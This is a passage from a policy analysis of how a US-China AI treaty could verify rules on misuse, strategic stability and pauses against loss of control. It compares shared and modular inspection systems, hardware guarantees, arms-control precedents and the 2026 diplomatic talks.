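False alarms are a more ordinary problem, and layers can help with them. Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. If one honest check in a million fails because of a faulty chip or a software error, the verifier will see several apparent violations every day. It can't treat each one as cheating, but if it ignores them all, a state that cheats can blame the evidence on a malfunction. When a tap reports a mismatch but the power readings and repeated run look normal, a broken tap is more likely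 than cheating. When several layers disagree with the declaration, the verifier will want to see more of the underlying data. The two governments would need to agree in advance how much the prover must then reveal, because otherwise a malfunction could lead to an innocent state's secrets being exposed.

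## Which aims can share one verification system

Governments could give inspectors the same access for every rule in a treaty, or more access for some rules than for others. Uniform access is simpler and cheaper, but it works only if one level is enough to enforce every rule and still safe for the states that grant it.

### The overlap test

As in Coe and Vaynman's model, every rule has a minimum level of access that deters cheating and a maximum that states can safely grant. Rules can share the same level of access only if the highest of their minimums is no higher than the lowest of their maximums.

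The numbers in this example are invented, and the single scale is a simplification. It runs from 0, where the verifier has only its own satellites and spies, to 1, where its inspectors see everything.

| Rule | Floor | Ceiling | Why the range might lie there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release rule (misuse) | 0.2 | 0.7 | Every state has its own reasons to keep weights from criminals, so light checks may do. Very deep access would spread dangerous details. |
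| No-hidden-lead rule (stability) | 0.4 | 0.6 | The rival has to see totals and trends, but seeing much more would help it plan an attack. |
| Pause (loss of control) | 0.65 | 0.9 | Inspectors have to rule out secret projects. Governments that fear a catastrophe will put up with a lot. |

The release rule and the no-hidden-lead rule can share a system at any level from 0.4 to 0.6. If the pause is added, no level works for all three, because the pause needs at least 0.65 and the no-hidden-lead rule allows at most 0.6. The pause could still share a system with just the release rule, at a level between 0.65 and 0.7.

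The ranges can move. Sealed checks raise the ceilings because inspectors learn fewer secrets. Where such tools don't exist yet, inspectors can often use more access instead, such as physical visits to data centres, according to Scher and Thiergart (2024) in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They find this encouraging because governments with enough political will wouldn't have to wait for the tools. But a treaty signed in a hurry would need deeper access than one signed after years of engineering, and they expect the vast majority of their approaches to need years of research first. A frightened government would accept more inspection, so the ceilings might rise too, but nobody knows whether they would rise enough.

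### Unequal access and larger bargains

Inspectors don't need the same access at every site. Commercial data centres hold relatively few military secrets, so the no-hidden-lead rule might allow access of up to 0.8 there. Access between 0.65 and 0.7 would then satisfy all three rules at those sites. At military sites, the no-hidden-lead rule might limit access to 0.5, which would fall even further short of what the pause requires than a single limit for all sites. States would then have to rely on sealed checks and intelligence at military sites, or accept a pause with a known gap.

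The treaty can also give inspectors different levels of access to different things. They might get the serial number of every chip and a pass or fail result for every test, but no information about staff.

States can also close a gap by linking issues, so that each gains more from the whole package and can tolerate more leaks. In the worked example of Coe and Vaynman's model, no deal was possible at a leak rate of 3.3, because the floor was 0.56 and the ceiling 0.47. Suppose the two states also get a joint benefit worth 0.5, equal to 5 percent of the 10 they were already dividing, and lose it if the deal collapses. A deal then becomes possible. The ceiling rises to just over 0.6, and the floor falls to about 0.25 because a cheat has more to lose.

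For AI, the benefit might be a supply of chips or access to frontier models. It has to be something a state would be willing to withhold. A government could respond to a breach of the training ceiling by stopping chip sales, but it would be foolish to stop warning its rival about stolen weights, since terrorists could use them against either country.

Linking also can't raise a limit on inspections that exists because the inspections undermine the aim they are meant to serve. Chips may compensate a state that refuses access because it would lose trade secrets, but if access makes a surprise attack easier, supplying chips doesn't change that.

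### The aims in pairs

One verification system can serve the misuse and stability aims fairly well, mainly because neither requires a search for every small cluster. The two aims conflict over who may read test results and who may own the technology. A treaty can address the first conflict by sending dangerous details to specialists and only a score to the rival government. Ownership is harder to settle, because a group of states that keeps dangerous models to itself alarms the states outside it. A shared system therefore works best with a rule that delays the release of dangerous models everywhere and applies to the group's own members.

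Misuse and loss of control both call for tests before people start using a model. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an article on Tsinghua University's website, Dong wants developers to test models for the ability to write attack code and spread dangerous knowledge, and for deception and manipulation. A single round of testing could cover both aims. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a plain-language version of Scher and Thiergart's work, AI capabilities are still outpacing evaluators' ability to test them, but evaluators might catch up if governments slowed development.

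The aims begin to conflict when a pause covers research, because its auditors could leak cheap training methods. In the example, the pause and the release rule overlap only at the very top of the range the release rule allows.

The loss-of-control and stability aims have no overlap in the example, even though both involve checking chips, data centres and the largest training runs. They differ in how thoroughly inspectors must search, because a hidden project too small to produce a decisive lead could still alarm a government that fears an uncontrollable system. Both aims can use the same chip count, but they need separate rules for searches.

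When a treaty involves several kinds of access, three aims can be compatible in pairs but not all together. Suppose the pause needs access of 0.6 to data centres and the release rule needs 0.6 to test results. To keep the peace, the two kinds of access must add up to no more than 1, because a rival can combine what it learns from both. Any two of these requirements can be met together, but all three cannot, because the total access would be 1.2. Negotiators who settled each pair separately could therefore promise more openness than any of them could safely allow. This problem would not arise if access were a single scale, because three ranges that overlap in pairs would always have a point in common.

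### What belongs in a common base

Scher and Thiergart consider three example policy goals: finding out where AI chips are, checking that known chips are not doing a large training run, and checking that a model evaluation is authentic. The second goal depends on the first, because the verifier has to locate the chips before it can set aside the facilities that couldn't support a large run and check the rest. Checking an evaluation mainly requires proof that the tested model is the one in use, which doesn't depend on a national count of chips. Chip tracking is therefore a natural base for several rules, and evaluation checks can be a separate part of the system.

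Even chip tracking forces a choice between aims. Inspectors could start visiting data centres almost immediately to count chips and install cameras, but they would see inside the buildings. Alternatively, servers around the world could verify a chip's rough location by timing its responses. This might reveal only the chip's general location, which is much better for stability. But a well-resourced state could extract the chip's secret key and fake the responses, which is worse for a pause. A treaty could send inspectors to commercial sites and reserve the remote method for sensitive ones.

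*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) suggests a more general starting point. The paper, which the Safe AI Forum published on 24 November with both Chinese and Western authors, examines how to turn governance goals into concrete, checkable claims. It discusses three complementary ways to check them, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which correspond roughly to people, cryptography and hardware.

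This approach can show which parts of a system to share. For the no-hidden-lead rule, a state might claim that it has listed every cluster above an agreed size and reported its largest training runs, and that its best model got a certain score. For a training ceiling, it would make the same claim about clusters and add that no run exceeded the limit. For the release rule, it would claim that a model passed its tests and that the weights are in a secure facility. The first two rules share the claim about clusters, so the verifier should check it once and use the result for both.

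| What the verifier examines | Why the aims can share it, or why they can't | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks and data centres | Loss of control and stability both depend on an accurate total. Misuse benefits less. | Shared declarations, without floor plans |
| Large-scale use of compute | The same accounts can reveal a forbidden run and a possible hidden lead. | Shared accounts, with the contents sealed |
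| Serious incidents | Early warning helps whether the cause is a thief, a runaway model or a failed test. | Shared channel |
| Test results | Specialists, safety researchers and the rival government need different amounts of detail. | Separate rules for each reader |
| Military sites | A hidden project is most worrying here, and so is a leak. | Separate rules, with sealed or remote checks |
| Research personnel | Only a research ban requires much access, and a list of key people would help foreign spies. | Separate rules, used only if the treaty restricts research |

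The shared parts of a verification system would need common measures. Compute thresholds and breakout time are possible ones, though neither helps much in estimating what a small group could do with a stolen model.

Shih and colleagues write that the mechanisms vary in maturity and that finding arrangements both countries can accept will take further research and testing. Dong is more confident that cryptography can already prove to outsiders that something happened without revealing weights or data. The two positions are compatible if "something" means one run of one model rather than everything a country's chips did.

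### One kind of hardware for several aims

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) go further than a shared register of chips. They start from the tamper-proof chip enclosures, each with its own supervising processor, that they and their colleagues proposed. An international body would oversee production and keep a registry of chip factories, relevant chips and data centres. They deliberately leave open what policies this body would serve, but elsewhere they consider using the same hardware to limit the spread of AI for misuse, uphold safety norms against loss of control, and support strategic stability.

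The hardware's stability uses include guarantees about the balance of power and each state's sovereignty. It is attractive for this purpose because it is meant to support verifiable claims about a chip's future behaviour as well as its past. With ordinary disclosure, a worried government learns how far behind it is today. If a device limited how much computing power either side could put into a single project, that government would also learn something about how far behind it could be next year. The leading state might not have to reveal the exact size of its lead, because both governments would know there was a limit on how fast the lead could grow.

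That would partly avoid the conflict between the no-hidden-lead rule and sealed checks, since the rule exists to disclose what the checks hide. But better algorithms could still widen a gap on the same number of chips, and the two governments would first have to agree on a fair limit. A state that is behind will want a limit that lets it catch up.

Shared hardware also protects the aims unequally. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one device in every thousand closely, to see whether anyone has tampered with it during manufacture. The chance of catching a compromised batch then depends on its size:

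| Compromised devices | Chance that testers examine at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 percent |
| 1,000 | 63 percent |
| 5,000 | More than 99 percent |

Someone who wants to break the rules on training needs many compromised devices and would probably fail. But Aarne and Petrie point out that someone who wants to extract a powerful model may need only one. The same test gives good assurance against secret training but almost none against model theft. Aarne and Petrie add that malicious actors could probably still get small amounts of unregistered compute, though this wouldn't prevent the system from governing the most powerful models. Preventing misuse would therefore require extra protection for model weights, however good the shared system was.

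Rival blocs might not trust a single design. Aarne and Petrie consider giving each device two security processors, one made by each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs don't match. Neither bloc would have to trust the other's processor to enforce the rules. However, either might be able to disable the other's chips by making its own processor give a mismatched output. Military planners would see that as a weapon, so this safeguard against cheating could weaken stability. Aarne and Petrie raise a similar worry about letting one bloc make the other's security processors, because hidden flaws could let it restrict the other's chips in unexpected ways.

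### One treaty, a common base or separate agreements

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One treaty with one inspectorate | States can trade concessions on one aim for gains on another, and each site gets one set of visitors. | A quarrel over the hardest rule can block all the others. |
| A common base with separate modules | States count the chips once and consent separately to deeper access. | A weak base undermines several modules, and states can avoid the demanding ones. |
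| Separate agreements | Each aim can proceed at its own speed, with its own members and inspectors. | Nobody may have the whole picture, and repeated inspections reveal more secrets. |

In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues rely on one halt to serve all three aims, which is close to the single-treaty design. This is efficient if governments accept a halt, because they need only one set of inspections. But a government that wants only protection from terrorists would have to accept inspectors in its laboratories to get it.

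Less drastic rules can also share a system. Cankaya describes a single system for verifying compute that enforces several rules. One rule requires approval before anyone uses an AI system, even inside the company that built it, perhaps through a standard set of tests. Another bans particular uses, including fraud, covert influence campaigns and helping unapproved people with dangerous weapons. The same records of what the chips ran could be evidence of compliance with both rules. But checking for approval requires the verifier to know which model was running, while checking for banned uses requires someone to examine what people asked the model to do, which is much more intrusive.

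Separate agreements would keep that intrusion out of the other rules, but they would also make it easier to hide chips. Suppose a country owns a million advanced chips. Inspectors under a civilian treaty account for 600,000 of them, and inspectors under a military agreement account for another 350,000. Each group could assume that the chips it hadn't counted fell under the other agreement, so neither would know that 50,000 were missing unless it could see the other's total.

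A common base therefore seems the best of the three designs. It would hold one national total, an account of large-scale use and an incident channel. Modules on weapons tests, training limits or military AI would each have their own access rules. A state could join the base before it agreed to a pause, and the inspectors who counted its chips wouldn't automatically see its test results.

The modular design depends on the base being useful by itself. If every important state joined the base but declined every module, the world would have good statistics on chips but very little control over AI. The module that states find easiest to accept may also be the least useful.

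Governments could also forgo shared verification. *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* (Sheehan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment commentary, proposes "AI safety in parallel" as a modest and pragmatic approach in which the two governments each make their own AI safer without inspecting each other. This suits dangers that a state would want to prevent whatever its rival did. It is a poor fit for a training ceiling, because a state may be willing to stop only if it knows the other has stopped too.

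### What earlier treaties combined

Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* makes the main historical argument that a treaty can serve several purposes. It traces three purposes to different beliefs about what causes war. People who blame the arms industry and its influence want disarmament, those who blame weapons that reward striking first want stability, and those who blame aggressive states want to keep an advantage over them. American policymakers rarely settled this disagreement and often pursued agreements that offered something to each group.

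Maurer's main example is the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which tightly restricted defences against long-range missiles. Over the treaty's life, its supporters advanced disarmament, stability and advantage together, partly because the camps were thinking about different periods. Supporters of disarmament tend to accept small steps towards a distant goal, whereas supporters of stability want an immediate and permanent fix. If one camp benefits soon and another later, they can support the same treaty without agreeing on its purpose.

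An AI treaty could use timing in a similar way. States might get an incident channel now, better defences against misuse within a year or two, and the option of a pause after that. But the ABM Treaty is only weak evidence that the three AI aims could share inspectors. The superpowers checked compliance mostly with satellites, which could see missile defence sites because they were large. The three camps also wanted different things from the treaty. They could all use the same facts to judge whether Moscow was complying, whereas checking the three AI aims requires different facts.

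In Maurer's account, states sometimes use arms control to seek advantage, competing with each other in the name of peace. In the naval treaties between the world wars, the United States and Britain imposed a ratio of ten to six on Japan, which later cheated. A restriction on AI that reduced misuse could also lock in one country's lead, and its rival would have precedent for suspecting that the restriction was intended to do so.

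The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is a closer precedent for a common base. Most countries without nuclear weapons let it account for their nuclear material under a standard agreement. In 1997, after learning how much Iraq had hidden, the agency created an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Iran agreed to further measures in 2015. Several regional treaties that ban nuclear weapons also rely on the same inspectors.

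The United States and Russia used their own inspectors, under separate treaties, to check the limits on each other's arsenals. The IAEA's system served mainly nonproliferation, and the two powers handled verification for stability themselves. AI verification may be divided in a similar way, because the United States and China are unlikely to let a large international staff compare their military capabilities. The division would be harder to maintain for AI, however, because the same data centre can serve a bank and an army on the same day.

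The Biological Weapons Convention has no verification protocol, but that didn't stop governments from building strong inspections for nuclear material and, later, chemical weapons. If one treaty had covered all three, the difficulty of verifying biological weapons might have delayed the other inspections for decades. But the Soviet Union joined the convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme. States could likewise sign a separate agreement on AI misuse because it demands so little of them, and then secretly violate it.

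### The dangers of sharing

Governments can gradually add tasks to a shared system. Once monitors can check which model a data centre is running, a government may ask them to check for fraud and then for political influence campaigns. Cankaya's example already includes such campaigns among the banned uses, and the two governments are unlikely to agree on what counts as one. A state that expects tasks to be added will resist even a harmless first step. Letting states consent to each module separately would help, as it did with the Additional Protocol.

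The system would also concentrate power. Whoever controlled its rules could decide which models other countries may run, and an intruder could learn everyone's secrets. Aarne and Petrie consider requiring designated approvers to agree before anyone changes the rules in the hardware, with a baseline set of rules to fall back on. This would protect states from a hostile update, but it would also let any approver veto the regular threshold adjustments that will be needed as chips and algorithms improve.

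A shared system also carries the risk that one scandal discredits verification for every aim. If three separate systems each have an independent 10 percent chance of a serious failure in a year, there is a 27 percent chance that at least one fails, but only a 0.1 percent chance that all three do. A single shared system with the same 10 percent risk would have fewer failures than the three combined, but each failure would leave every aim without verification. In Iraq, the CIA's use of UN inspection teams gave the government grounds to distrust even visits that had nothing to do with the CIA.

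Modules limit the damage only if they are separate in practice. If the same people, machines and suppliers handle all of them, a state that discovers a spy in the test module will also stop trusting the chip count.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China have so far agreed only to talk and to warn each other, which doesn't require inspectors. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), they held their first AI dialogue during trade talks in September. At the end of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, they announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official versions of the announcement. They match closely, except that the American version uses the term "super intelligence" for the technology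 and gives the date of the next exchange as "by November 2026", while the Chinese version gives it as "in November 2026".

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Keeping that work separate from the AI channel makes some sense, because a company reporting a runaway test and a general explaining a troop movement need to reach different people. But some incidents belong to both. IAPS's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from an American think tank, would apply the modular design on a small scale, putting a coordinating group above military and civilian subgroups and phasing them in.

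The governments have left the important details open, at least in public. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel or what each side would tell the other. On 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments still hadn't officially said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. The reporting threshold matters because a duty to report only confirmed attacks would have missed the test intrusions of 2026, while a duty to report every odd result would overwhelm the channel's staff.

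Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the November dialogue to cover methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in command of them, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi calling for coordination on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control. Neither that article nor the Reuters report published by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) mentions a session of the dialogue, so it is unclear whether the dialogue has met since September.

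Bessent announced that the two presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in major military decisions involving AI. This serves the stability aim by restricting how states use AI, as Vaynman and Volpe recommend, without requiring either army to open its data centres. But it is almost impossible to verify, because an inspector can't easily tell whether an officer weighed a machine's advice or approved it in two seconds. Xinhua's account of the meeting reports only Xi's more general wish for human control.

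A larger treaty still looks distant. At the same summit Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Three days earlier the Commerce Department had tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent also said that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. A Chinese official who hears that will wonder whether a shared count of chips would mainly help Washington enforce its export controls. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that competition over hardware, talent and military uses makes the talks vulnerable to concerns about intent, access and verification.

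These conditions help explain why people often propose starting with misuse by non-state actors. Both governments would suffer from a terrorist with a biological weapon, and neither has to reveal how close it is to a decisive lead to help stop one. They already cooperate on drugs and online fraud, and Xi told Trump that this work had produced good results and could go deeper. Misuse has the lowest floor in the overlap test. Each state would want to do much of the work, such as securing weights, at home anyway.

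Such a start requires little, which also limits what it can achieve. Two governments could exchange warnings and testing methods for years without counting any chips, and they would still have no basis for verifying a pause or a no-hidden-lead rule. IFP, another American think tank, recommends also using the dialogue with China for the harder task of developing joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and preparing measures to verify compliance. The two countries could begin that work with test equipment and dummy data, before either has to decide whether to let the other into a real data centre.
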